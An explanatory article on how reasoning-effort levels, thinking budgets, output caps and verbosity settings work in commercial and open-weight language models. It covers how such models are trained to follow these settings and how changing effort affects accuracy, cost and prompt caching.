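# Reasoning-effort settings and thinking budgets in deployed language models

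## What a reasoning setting controls

A reasoning setting controls how much reasoning a large language model writes out before it answers. A large language model generates text one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from all the text before it. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that writes out its reasoning, mostly hidden from the user, before it replies. Anthropic and Google now sell models of the same kind.

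Reasoning often improves a model's answer, but it costs money and takes time, so all three companies let people adjust how much the model does. The control may be a slider in a chat application, a word such as "low" or "high" in a programmer's request, or a number. These controls act on different things, though they look similar.

### Tokens and written steps

Models read and write in tokens, which can be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. In English, a token is about four characters or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. A model generates reasoning tokens while working towards an answer. Users usually do not see these tokens, but vendors charge for them as output. They can easily outnumber the tokens in the answer. In an example usage record in Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* (July 2026), 312 of the 348 output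 tokens are reasoning tokens. OpenAI's developer guide to reasoning models (November 2026) gives the usual range as a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem.

The usual explanation for why writing out intermediate steps helps a language model starts from how the model computes. Each token takes one pass through the network, and a pass involves roughly the same amount of computation whether the next token is easy or hard. A model that must answer at once has to fit the whole calculation into very few passes. With room for working, it can split the calculation into steps. To multiply 4,738 by 296, for example, it can write 4,738 × 300 = 1,421,400, then 4,738 × 4 = 18,952, then subtract to get 1,402,448. Each line is easy given the lines above it, and each result becomes input for the next pass, so the text serves as memory. The model also has room to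 notice a mistake and go back. But a wrong intermediate result becomes input too, and later steps may build on it.

### What o1 showed in 2024

OpenAI trained o1 to produce long chains of working and revise them, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The central claim of OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) was that accuracy rose smoothly with more of this training and, separately, with more computation during answering. The evidence for the effect of computation during answering is a chart of o1's scores on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. The chart's horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each equal step along it multiplies the computation by the same factor.

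The post's AIME scores are weaker evidence that longer reasoning helps. On the 2024 exam, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of problems on average (an appendix to the same post gives 9.3%), and o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. But the models differ in training as well as in how long they reason, and the comparison cannot separate these effects. OpenAI raised o1's score to 83% by running each problem 64 times and taking the most common answer, and to 93% by running it 1,000 times and letting a learned scoring function choose. These methods use more computation without making each attempt's reasoning longer, and an effort setting does not necessarily affect them.

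Voting also helped much less on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where a vote over 64 attempts raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%. Voting corrects scattered errors but not errors that the model makes nearly every time, so these repeated errors probably made up a larger share of o1's mistakes in science than in mathematics.

In OpenAI's own tests, human raters did not prefer o1-preview, the early release, to GPT-4o on some natural-language tasks. In *OpenAI o1 results*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, described the new models' scores on those puzzles as modest compared with their results in mathematics and programming. The o1 results did not establish how much one model gains on one task when only the amount of reasoning changes. Adjustable settings make it possible to test this, provided the experimenter knows which setting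 is changing.

### Effort, budget, cap and verbosity

An **effort level** is a named setting that influences how much a model reasons without fixing an amount. Anthropic's *Effort*, the documentation for this setting on its Claude models (November 2026), calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At a low level, Claude still reasons about a sufficiently hard problem, but less than at a high level. OpenAI's guide also describes effort as guidance, and says its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks at every level. The same level can therefore produce very different amounts of reasoning on two questions. Anthropic warns that a given level also produces different amounts of reasoning on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5.

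A low effort level does not, by definition, cap the number of reasoning tokens a model can use. In a thread on Google's developer forum whose title begins *thinkingLevel*, one developer reported that Gemini 3.5 Flash, set to low, had used about 64,000 reasoning tokens on trivial prompts and returned no answer. The report is unconfirmed, and the developer suspected that the search tool was involved.

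A **thinking budget** is a number of tokens that the developer sets for reasoning alone. Vendors differ slightly in how they describe it. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* (August 2025) presented it as the maximum Claude may use, and noted that Claude might not use all of a large budget. AWS's *Extended thinking*, written for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud, calls it "a target rather than a strict limit". Google Cloud describes a "soft upper limit" for Gemini models before the third generation, and Google's Gemini developer guide (September 2026) says the model "might overflow or underflow the token budget". It is safest to treat the number as a target. The usage record returned with each response gives the actual figure. Both Anthropic and Google have since steered developers using newer models towards named levels.

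An **output cap** is the only hard limit of the four. It applies to every token the model generates in a response, including both reasoning and answer, and generation stops when the total reaches the cap. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* describes models that decide for each request whether to reason and for how long. The developer sets no thinking budget and controls cost with an output cap, which Claude never exceeds, and an effort level, which does not guarantee a particular token count. The cap applies to a single request. A program that lets Claude call tools makes a new request after each tool result, each with its own cap, so the total for the task can be far higher than the cap.

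**Verbosity** is the length of the visible answer. OpenAI introduced a separate setting for it with the GPT-5 series, with the values low, medium and high. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools*, gpt-5-mini produced 560, 849 and 1,288 output tokens at these three values when asked for a poem about a boy and his first dog, and 575, 943 and 2,381 when asked for a short sorting program. The longest version of the program included unrequested command-line options and usage notes. These figures give only a rough idea of the setting's effect, because they come from single runs and include any reasoning tokens.

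Whether effort also changes the length of the answer depends on the model. Anthropic generally describes effort as affecting all output, including the reply and tool calls, but it notes that on Claude Opus 5 a change of effort "does not reliably shorten responses", and that on Claude Fable 5.2 it barely alters reply length. For both models, Anthropic recommends asking for a shorter reply in the prompt. Answer length is therefore poor evidence of how much a model reasoned, since even a short answer may follow thousands of reasoning tokens.

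### Who sets them

Developers who use a vendor's programming interface (API) have the most control. They can set effort and an output cap, and on some models a thinking budget or verbosity as well. If they don't set effort, the model uses the vendor's default, which is high for Claude Opus 5 and medium for Opus 5.5. The vendor also sets a maximum for the output cap, which is 128,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

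Users of a chat application get a simpler choice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* (November 2026) describes a slider that runs from Instant to Extra High on the GPT-6 models, with the upper positions reserved for certain paid plans. Administrators of business workspaces may restrict which models their members can use. Comparing slider positions does not always isolate the effect of more reasoning. The Pro option runs GPT-6 Astra, while the positions below it run GPT-6 Sol, so moving up to Pro changes both the model and the amount of reasoning. ChatGPT may also continue with a different model when a user's allowance for the thinking levels runs out.

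Users can adjust effort in Claude's own applications too, and Anthropic counts the reasoning against their usage limit. Someone using another company's product built on one of these models may have no control over the setting, because that company's developers have already chosen it. They can still try to influence reasoning through the wording of their messages. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* suggests adding "Please think hard before responding" to a message to encourage reasoning on that turn, but warns that the effect can depend on the exact phrasing.

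### A request capped at 300 tokens

An example in OpenAI's guide shows how the effort setting can conflict with the output cap. A developer asks GPT-6.2 Astra, at medium effort, for a short script that takes a matrix written as "[1,2],[3,4],[5,6]" and prints its transpose (the matrix with rows and columns exchanged). The request caps output at 300 tokens, about 225 words of English. That might be enough for the script alone, but the model's reasoning also counts toward the cap.

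If the model finishes within the cap, the developer gets the script. If it reaches the cap partway through the script, the developer gets only part of it. If the reasoning alone uses all 300 tokens, the developer gets no answer. In the last two cases, the API marks the response "incomplete" and gives the output cap as the reason. OpenAI still charges for the input and reasoning tokens.

The failed request's 300 output tokens would cost only 1.5 cents at OpenAI's listed price of $50 per million for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. But the guide recommends that developers starting out leave at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and the answer, and a failure at that size would cost $1.25. Large caps do not prevent the problem. A Gemini 2.5 Pro user posted a log of the same failure on Google's forum under the title *Thinking ate all the tokens and hit MAX_TOKENS*. The reply recommended a thinking budget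 of 1,024 tokens, which makes a repeat less likely but does not rule it out, because the model can exceed the budget.

When a response hits the cap, Anthropic suggests raising the cap if the task needed the reasoning, or lowering the effort if it did not. A researcher who raises effort without raising the cap may record more failures at the higher level, counting some runs as wrong when the cap had only cut them off.

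### Accuracy, stability and visibility

Three outcomes matter when the setting changes. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Answer stability is how often the model gives the same answer when someone repeats or rewords the question or runs it at another setting. Visibility is how much of the process behind the answer the user can inspect.

A model generally picks its tokens with some randomness, so it may answer the same question differently each time. To measure accuracy, testers therefore run each question several times (k) and summarise the results in one of two ways. **Mean@k** is the share of all runs that are correct. **Pass@k** is the share of questions that the model gets right in at least one of its k runs. The two are identical when k = 1, so the "pass@1" scores that OpenAI published for o1 are ordinary accuracy.

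With more runs they come apart. Suppose that three models each answer five questions four times.

| Model | Correct runs out of 4, for each question | mean@4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 | 60% | 60% |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 25% | 100% |
| C | 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 60% | 100% |

Model B has a perfect pass@4 score and model A has a mediocre one, but a person who asks B a question once gets a wrong answer three times out of four. Allowing more runs can raise a model's pass@k score without making the model more reliable. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, and its runs are independent, its chance of at least one success in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.25, that chance is 68% with four runs and 94% with ten.

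Pass@k is a fair measure where something can pick out the correct attempt, as a set of tests can for a computer program. OpenAI's o1 post describes a similar case, in which a version of o1 with extra training in programming attempted the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem, which OpenAI's selection method chose from many candidates. Choosing the 50 at random would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, because the contest's grader picked out the successful submissions. Someone who asks for legal or medical advice has no such grader and has to rely on the answer the model gives.

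Mean@k also doesn't show whether a model's answers are consistent across runs. Models A and C both score 60%, but A gets the same questions right every time, while C's result on any question depends on the run. Changing the setting could make a model like A behave like C without changing its average accuracy, so stability has to be measured separately.

Neither of the others determines how much of the reasoning a developer can see. OpenAI's API reports how many reasoning tokens a response used. It does not return the reasoning text as the model generated it, but developers can request a summary. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* describes a choice between a summary and an empty field, at the same price.

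## How open-weight models are made to follow a setting

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about how they train a model to respond to an effort level. More is known about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. For some of these models, software outside the model interrupts the reasoning, while others have been trained to reason for longer or shorter when instructed. Researchers ran influential experiments with both approaches in early 2025, and the main open-weight models of 2026 rely chiefly on training.

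### Asking for a length

The simplest method is to write the desired length into the prompt, but it works only within limits. In experiments for *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (2024), researchers gave a model smaller and smaller token budgets. Its output shrank at first, then grew again once the budget became too small to be feasible. A budget of 10 tokens produced a much longer response than a reasonable budget did. The researchers explain that the model ignored a limit it could not meet and went back to longer reasoning.

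In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) had similar trouble with a model they had trained. They further trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 1,000 difficult questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini. They then compared several ways of limiting the new model's reasoning on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME.

When the prompt stated a maximum number of tokens, the model stayed within it in two of five test runs (40%). It could not count tokens reliably, even after training meant to teach it to. When the prompt instead limited the number of reasoning steps, at roughly 100 tokens each, the model kept to the limit in 60% of runs, but the total length hardly changed because it wrote longer steps when given fewer. A general instruction to think for a short or a long time, without a number, could change how much the model reasoned. The percentages are rough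 because each method had at most five runs, each covering the whole exam at one limit.

### Budget forcing

A reasoning model generates a special marker when its reasoning ends, and then writes the answer. In **budget forcing**, Muennighoff and colleagues' own method, software controls when that marker appears, so the method does not depend on the model's ability to count.

To enforce a maximum, the software counts reasoning tokens and inserts the marker that ends reasoning when the count reaches the limit. It may also add the words "Final Answer:". The model continues from the altered text and gives the best answer it has, because an answer normally follows the marker. To enforce a minimum, the software blocks the marker and can add the word "Wait" instead. The model then keeps reasoning, often by checking what it has just written. In the paper's example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry"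 and began to end its reasoning. After "Wait" was added, it went through the word again and found three.

Budget forcing kept every run within its limit because it cuts off the text there. Using it to extend reasoning brought a more modest benefit, raising the model's AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more correct answers out of 30. The gain had flattened out by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

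The cut can also come in the middle of a calculation, and the model then has to answer from whatever it has written so far. It can't choose a shorter method to fit the limit, because it isn't told the limit in advance.

Alibaba's Qwen3 models, released in 2025, have a thinking budget that lets developers cap the number of reasoning tokens but sets no minimum. When the reasoning reaches the cap, the software cuts it off and prompts the model for its answer.

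Developers can also turn reasoning off on some Qwen3 models, including Qwen3-32B, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). LG's EXAONE 4.0 also has modes with and without reasoning. LG trained a single model on both kinds of response together, according to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

### A keyword in the system prompt

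OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b have three effort levels: low, medium and high (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). The developer chooses one by putting its keyword in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's first message. The keyword is ordinary text, and it changes the reasoning only because OpenAI trained the models to reason at shorter or greater length in response to it. Nothing counts tokens or interrupts the model while it runs.

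*Medmarks* (2026), a study of models on medical tasks, reports that higher effort levels tend to produce more reasoning tokens and that medium is the default. In *BiasTrace* (2026), gpt-oss-120b averaged 24 reasoning tokens at low effort and 86 at medium on questions designed to reveal social bias. The median at low effort was zero, so at least half of the responses contained no reasoning. On easy enough questions, then, low effort can amount to switching reasoning off.

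### L1's length reward

A keyword leaves the amount of reasoning open. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, tried to train a model to hit an exact number. They used a small model, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which already had training in mathematical reasoning, and 40,000 mathematics questions with known answers. To each question they added the instruction "Think for n tokens", with n drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning, with this reward for each response:

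r = C − α × |T − N|

C is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. T is the requested number of tokens, N is the number generated, and α is 0.0003. The vertical bars mean absolute value, so a response loses 0.0003 for every token above or below the target.

Suppose that a prompt asks for 2,000 tokens.

| Response | Tokens generated | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, on target | 2,000 | 1 |
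| Correct, 1,000 tokens over | 3,000 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens under | 1,000 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 |
| Wrong, on target | 2,000 | 0 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens over | 3,000 | 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 |

A correct answer that misses the requested length by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7, while a wrong answer of exactly the right length earns 0. Because α is so small, correctness nearly always counts for more than matching the requested length. A correct answer earns less than that wrong answer if it misses by more than about 3,333 tokens, which can happen only when the requested length is very short or very long. If the prompt asks for 100 tokens and the model takes 3,900 to reach the correct answer, the reward is 1 − 1.14 = −0.14, less than the 0 it would earn for a wrong answer in 100 tokens.

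The formula also penalises efficiency. A model that could solve the problem in 1,000 tokens earns more by stretching its work to 2,000. Aggarwal and Welleck therefore trained a second version, L1-Max, that treats the number as a maximum:

r = C × clip(α × (T − N) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the result between 0 and 1. A wrong answer always gets 0, and a correct answer at exactly the limit gets 0.5. If α is again 0.0003, a correct answer gets 0.8 when it is 1,000 tokens under the limit and 0.2 when it is 1,000 over. The limit is soft even in training, because a hard cutoff would give the learning algorithm no signal about how far a response had missed the limit.

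At limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens, both versions of L1 scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than budget forcing on mathematics. Aggarwal and Welleck attribute the gap to L1's training on short reasoning and to its ability to fit its reasoning to the limit, whereas budget forcing often cuts reasoning off midway. They applied budget forcing to a model trained with room for 24,000 tokens, which put the method at a disadvantage.

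They also show L1 solving one problem at two lengths. The task is to find the largest real part of an expression with complex numbers, and the last stage requires adding 104,976 and 186,624. When asked for 512 tokens, L1 gave the sum as 391,600, which is 100,000 too high, and answered 625.6. When asked for 3,600 tokens, it added correctly and reached the correct answer, 540. Checking the addition would have caught the mistake, and L1 used words associated with checking and self-correction about twice as often in its 4,096-token outputs as in its 512-token ones. However, the researchers picked this pair of responses as an illustration, and L1 might not have made the mistake on another attempt at the shorter length.

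### How closely a model keeps to a requested length

Aggarwal and Welleck measured how far L1's responses strayed from the requested length, and measured again after 500 more steps of training.

| Type of question | Mean error | Root-mean-square error | Mean error, longer training | Root-mean-square error, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.0% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 10.0% |
| General reasoning | 21.2% | 31.4% | 10.9% | 16.8% |
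| General knowledge | 40.5% | 42.6% | 23.6% | 33.5% |

The 3% figure for mathematics understates how far individual responses miss the target length. It compares the average response length with the target, so a response that runs 500 tokens over cancels out one that falls 500 short. The root-mean-square error squares each miss before averaging, so misses in opposite directions don't cancel, and it is the better guide for someone sending a single request. On a request for 2,000 tokens, the 18.4% error for mathematics is a miss of about 370 tokens, compared with about 850 for general-knowledge questions.

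L1 was trained to control length only on mathematics, which probably explains much of the difference between the rows. On the knowledge questions, its length errors were largest when the prompt requested long reasoning. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that long reasoning is mostly unnecessary for these questions, and a model that already has the answer has little more to write.

Longer training substantially reduced most of the errors but slightly lowered accuracy at the longest lengths. The researchers think the likely cause is that a model held more tightly to its target has less freedom to keep working on a hard problem. *SelfBudgeter* (2025) avoids some of this conflict between length control and accuracy by using a reward that allows lengths within a set margin around the budget.

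L1 has 1.5 billion parameters, and its tests stopped at 3,600 tokens, so these percentages do not carry over to the much larger models that followed. Many of those models have effort levels instead of token targets, so a tester can check whether they reason more at "high" than at "low" but cannot measure how far they miss a target length.

### Prices instead of targets: DeepSeek

DeepSeek trains its 2026 models by penalizing long reasoning more heavily at low effort than at high effort, and the models learn the length that earns the most reward at each setting. Unlike L1, they are never given a requested number of tokens.

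The model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has three modes: Non-think, Think High and Think Max. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models by reinforcement learning. Each mode had its own length penalty and its own context window, which is the most text a model can handle at once. For its reasoning and knowledge tests, DeepSeek set the context window to 8,000 tokens for Non-think, 128,000 for Think High and 384,000 for Think Max.

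Users get one model, so DeepSeek then had to combine the specialists. It used on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from the specialists while writing its own responses. At each position in a response, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token, and so does each specialist. Training adjusts the student to reduce this quantity:

loss = sum over specialists i of wᵢ × D(student ‖ specialist i)

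D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the specialist's and is zero when they match. The weight wᵢ sets how much each specialist counts. DeepSeek used more than ten specialists in various subjects. So the student can learn to reason briefly in one mode and at length in another with a single set of parameters.

Think Max also relies on an instruction that DeepSeek puts at the start of the system prompt. It begins "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted" and tells the model to write out every intermediate step and rejected hypothesis. Comparing Think High with Think Max therefore tests the training and this instruction together.

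In September 2026, DeepSeek replaced the modes with a scale. The model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reads an effort value from 1 to 100 in its system prompt. During reinforcement learning, it wrote several responses to each problem at each of several effort values, and each response lost some reward for its length:

length penalty = min(M, k(b) × N / L)

N is the number of reasoning tokens, L is a fixed reference length, and M is the largest deduction a response can suffer. Once a response has reached M, further tokens cost nothing more. The price per token, k, depends on the effort value b:

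k(b) = k₀ × exp(−(b − b₀) / τ)

Here b₀ is the lowest effort value used in training and k₀ is the per-token penalty at that value. Each time the effort rises by τ, the penalty falls to about 37% of what it was. DeepSeek sets τ according to the spacing between the effort values it trains on. If τ were 25, the penalty at effort 75 would be 37% of the penalty at effort 50, and the penalty at effort 100 would be 14% of the penalty at effort 50.

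Training covers only some of the values, but developers who run the model themselves can choose others in between and get intermediate behaviour. The three named levels in DeepSeek's own API are low (50), high (75) and max (100). "Low" is therefore the middle of the model's scale, which is another reason not to compare levels across vendors by name.

### Kimi K3 and Inkling

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, another open-weight model of 2026, with a penalty for exceeding a budget set for each problem. Reasoning within the budget carries no penalty, whereas DeepSeek's formula penalizes reasoning from the first token.

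A budget of this kind has to be set for each problem, because the right amount of reasoning varies. *SelfBudgeter* describes one way to do this, though Moonshot may not have used the same one. The model estimates its own budget for each question, and the estimate is penalised if it exceeds a maximum. There is a maximum only when the original model could already answer the question correctly, and it equals the length of that earlier response.

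The American company Thinking Machines released Inkling with open weights in July 2026 (Hugging Face, *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*, 2026). Like DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Inkling takes a number as its effort setting. Thinking Machines' documentation page *thinking effort* gives the default as 0.9 and describes it as high effort. The company's software writes the value into a system message near the start of the conversation. Raschka, in *inkling architecture benchmark notes*, links the setting to a penalty for each token during training, the same basic idea that DeepSeek uses.

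Thinking Machines also advises developers who train Inkling further to generate the example responses at one fixed effort value and to put the same value in the system message during training. Mismatched values would presumably teach the model to associate a number with the wrong amount of reasoning, making the effort setting less reliable.

Users may never see the number, since a host can offer named levels instead. The hosting company Doubleword, for example, offers Inkling with seven, from none to max. The effect of a level like "medium" then depends on the host's choices as well as on Thinking Machines' training.

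### Why a higher level can fail where a lower one succeeds

Training with a price on tokens does give some reason to expect more accuracy at higher effort. Leave aside the cap on the penalty and suppose that training works perfectly. At high effort, with a price k per token, the model then behaves in the way that makes average accuracy minus k times average length as large as possible. Call its average accuracy at high effort A₂ and its average length L₂, and call the low-effort figures A₁ and L₁. Low-effort behaviour was also available to the model at high effort, so it cannot score better there:

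A₂ − k × L₂ ≥ A₁ − k × L₁

Rearranging gives A₂ − A₁ ≥ k × (L₂ − L₁), so if the model reasons for longer on average at high effort, its average accuracy must be at least as high.

The guarantee covers only averages. Suppose that, in a set of ten problems, moving from low to high effort raises the chance of success from 40% to 80% on six and lowers it from 90% to 70% on the other four. Average accuracy rises from 60% to 76%, and the average reward also rises if the penalty for the extra tokens is small enough, but a user with one of those four problems is still better off at low effort.

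DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's training rewards do not directly correct the model for failing a problem at effort 100 that it solves at 50. Training compares each response with others written for the same problem at the same effort value, so success at 50 does not lower the reward for a failure at 100. DeepSeek could have added a penalty for such failures, but its formula only reduces the penalty for reasoning as effort rises.

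Longer reasoning helps more on some problems than on others. In tests on 160 abductive-reasoning questions, which ask for the most plausible explanation, gpt-oss-20b did better at high effort than at low effort on the third of the questions that people found hardest, but not on the easiest third. On an easy problem, the extra tokens add little and may lead the model away from a correct answer.

Muennighoff and colleagues generated responses repeatedly until one came in under a chosen length, and found that accuracy fell as they allowed longer responses. Their explanation is that a short response tends to be one where the model was on the right track from the start, while a long one often contains mistakes and attempts to recover from them. If so, the extra length is partly a result of mistakes, and the experiment doesn't show how often extra reasoning causes them.

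Chance also produces reversals. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran Inkling four times on each GPQA Diamond question at each effort level. Medium effort solved 16 more questions than low overall, but it failed all four times on five questions that low effort had solved at least once. If the model has a 25% chance of solving a question at either level, the chance that it succeeds at least once in four attempts at low and never in four at medium is 0.68 × 0.32, or about 22%. Some of the five reversals may therefore be due to chance rather than a real loss, as Sun and colleagues also caution.

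Under conditions that differ from training, higher effort is not guaranteed to raise even the average score. On a simulated airline customer-service test in OpenAI's model card, gpt-oss-20b scored 42.6% at medium effort and 38.0% at high. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that high effort raised the overall scores of five models but lowered that of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3. In some of the tasks, which tested initiative, a shared workspace contained a problem that nobody had been asked to fix. On these, Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote 26% more tokens per run at high effort but made only 54 tool calls instead of 89. It used the extra reasoning on its assigned task, read less of the workspace, and missed the problem more often.

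## OpenAI: effort levels from none to max

OpenAI's commercial models, like its open-weight gpt-oss models, take a named effort level. The number of levels has grown from three to seven since the o-series, the line of reasoning models that began with o1. Each model accepts only some of the seven, so a setting that works on one model can fail on another. The default has also changed between releases.

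### From three levels to seven

The o-series had three effort levels: low, medium and high. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, added a lower level, minimal. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with AI* gives medium as GPT-5's default and notes that the setting also affects how readily the model calls tools. At a lower level, GPT-5 may therefore run fewer searches or open fewer files as well as reason less.

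In November 2025, GPT-5.1 added `none`, which switches reasoning off, and OpenAI made it the default. GPT-5.2 added `xhigh`, a level above `high`, which OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* lists among the new features. As of June 2026, OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, still listed `xhigh` as the highest level. GPT-5.6 added `max`, and OpenAI's *Model guidance* (September 2026) suggests that developers who already use `xhigh` compare the two levels on their own tasks.

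Of the four lines in the GPT-6 family, Astra is the most capable, Sol and Terra cost less, and Luna is the cheapest. The lines do not all accept the same levels, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* (November 2026). The default listed for GPT-6 Astra in the table comes from APIYI, a company that resells access to the model.

| Model | Levels accepted | Default |
|---|---|---|
| o-series | low, medium, high | medium |
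| GPT-5 | minimal, low, medium, high | medium |
| GPT-5.1 | none, low, medium, high | none |
| GPT-5.6 | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| GPT-6 Astra | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium, according to APIYI |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |

APIYI also notes that a request for max on GPT-6 Astra comes back labelled xhigh. Developers who buy access through a reseller may not get exactly the levels OpenAI lists.

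OpenAI launched its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Neither model accepts the effort level "none". OpenAI has published results for both at "max", so that is still the highest level.

If a developer sets the effort level to `none` for GPT-6 Astra, the API returns an error. OpenAI tells developers to use `low` instead. It also recommends that developers moving from `minimal` start with `low` and compare results before relying on it.

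### The difference between none and low

The model still adapts its reasoning to each request, so low effort can mean very little reasoning but does not guarantee an immediate answer. In OpenAI's guide, a sample response to "What is the capital of France?" at low effort contains a reasoning item before the answer. Its summary discusses adding a hint of Paris's charm and includes a plan to keep the reply short.

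OpenAI recommends none for tasks where delay matters most, such as voice, classification and quick lookups. It suggests low for drafting, data analysis and customer support, and medium for most other work. OpenAI's guide lists coding agents under both medium and high, and the company advises developers to test both levels on complex tasks. It recommends xhigh only where a developer's tests show a benefit large enough to justify the extra time and cost.

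At any effort level except none, developers using the GPT-6 models have to remove two settings, temperature and top_p, from their requests. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, and developers often lower it to make answers more repeatable. The top_p setting restricts the choice to the more likely tokens.

A researcher who tests GPT-6.1 Terra with effort set to none and temperature set to zero, then tests it at medium effort, has changed both the reasoning and the randomness. If the answers vary more at medium, either change could be the cause. Leaving temperature at its default in the first test at least avoids a second deliberate change.

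### Pro mode

**Pro mode** makes a model do more work on a request before it returns a single final answer. Developers can set it separately from the effort level on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models. GPT-5.6 has six effort levels and two modes, standard and pro, for twelve combinations.

OpenAI used to sell this kind of extra work as a separate model, such as gpt-5.5-pro. With GPT-5.6, a developer keeps the same model name and changes only the mode. That makes comparisons easier, but they still don't isolate the effect of longer reasoning. OpenAI describes pro mode as more "model work", which could mean longer reasoning, several attempts at the same problem (as in the votes with o1), or both.

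The price per token stays the same in pro mode, but OpenAI charges for all the tokens that go into the final answer, so if pro mode uses five times as many output tokens as standard mode, the output costs five times as much. OpenAI advises developers to start by switching only the mode, keeping their current model and effort level, and to measure whether the answers improve. It also warns against assuming that the highest effort is always best. This advice doesn't establish whether pro mode at low effort would beat standard mode at max on a given task.

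### Changing effort during a conversation

A long conversation may need different amounts of reasoning at different points. For example, someone using a coding assistant might ask several routine questions and then run into a difficult bug. The developer could raise the effort level for the next request, but this can make the request more expensive because of how OpenAI's prompt cache works.

Each new request includes the conversation so far, and the model has to process all of it before replying. To save work, OpenAI stores the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuses them when a later request begins exactly the same way. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens, or $0.40 when the input comes from the cache. Sending a 100,000-token conversation therefore costs 80 cents without the cache and 4 cents with it.

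If the effort level changes between requests, the prompt no longer matches the cached prefix. This is probably because the level is written into the text near the start of the prompt, as it is with gpt-oss, so changing it would affect everything after it.

For GPT-6 and later models, OpenAI offers a way to avoid this. The developer leaves the original effort level alone and adds a configuration update, a short item that sets a new level, just before the user's next message. The earlier conversation stays identical, so the cache still works. If the conversation began at low and the update selects high, the model uses high for every later response until another update changes the level, so a developer who wants high effort for only one answer has to add a second update afterwards.

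The effort field in each response gives the level set in the original request, even after an update. In this example, it would still read "low" while the model was working at high effort. Anyone comparing levels from saved logs therefore needs to record the updates as well.

Configuration updates don't work in pro mode or when several agents share a request. If OpenAI automatically compacts (shortens) a long conversation, the latest effort level carries over, but if the developer triggers the compaction, they have to specify the level again.

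### Effort as a tuning control

OpenAI advises developers to treat effort as "a tuning knob, not the primary way to recover quality". If answers are poor, it recommends checking that the prompt states the task, the constraints and the form of the answer. For long tasks, the prompt should also explain what counts as finished and how the model should check its work.

The advice makes sense because extra reasoning can't reliably supply information that the prompt leaves out. Suppose a developer wants a sales report based only on audited figures but doesn't say so. A model at high effort may check its arithmetic more carefully and still use unaudited figures. Adding a sentence to the prompt would fix the problem at any effort level.

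OpenAI also has some evidence that better prompts can improve results without more reasoning. In a sample of its tests with coding agents, shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15% and cut total token use by 41 to 66%. OpenAI presents these figures as a rough guide, since results depend on the task. The tests did not compare improving the prompt with raising the effort level.

### ChatGPT's router and thinking levels

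ChatGPT users have had different controls. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to send each message to either a fast model or one that reasons before answering. Users could also choose the reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, themselves.

Some users complained that GPT-5 Thinking took too long, according to TechRadar's *You can now toggle GPT-5’s thinking time for faster or smarter answers*. OpenAI responded by adding a thinking-time control on 17 September 2025, according to a copy of its release notes on Devicebase (2025). Plus and Business users could choose Standard or Extended. Subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan also got Light, the fastest option, and Heavy, the slowest.

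Standard became the default, although Plus users had been getting Extended, so Plus users who never changed the new setting got less thinking time from the same model than before.

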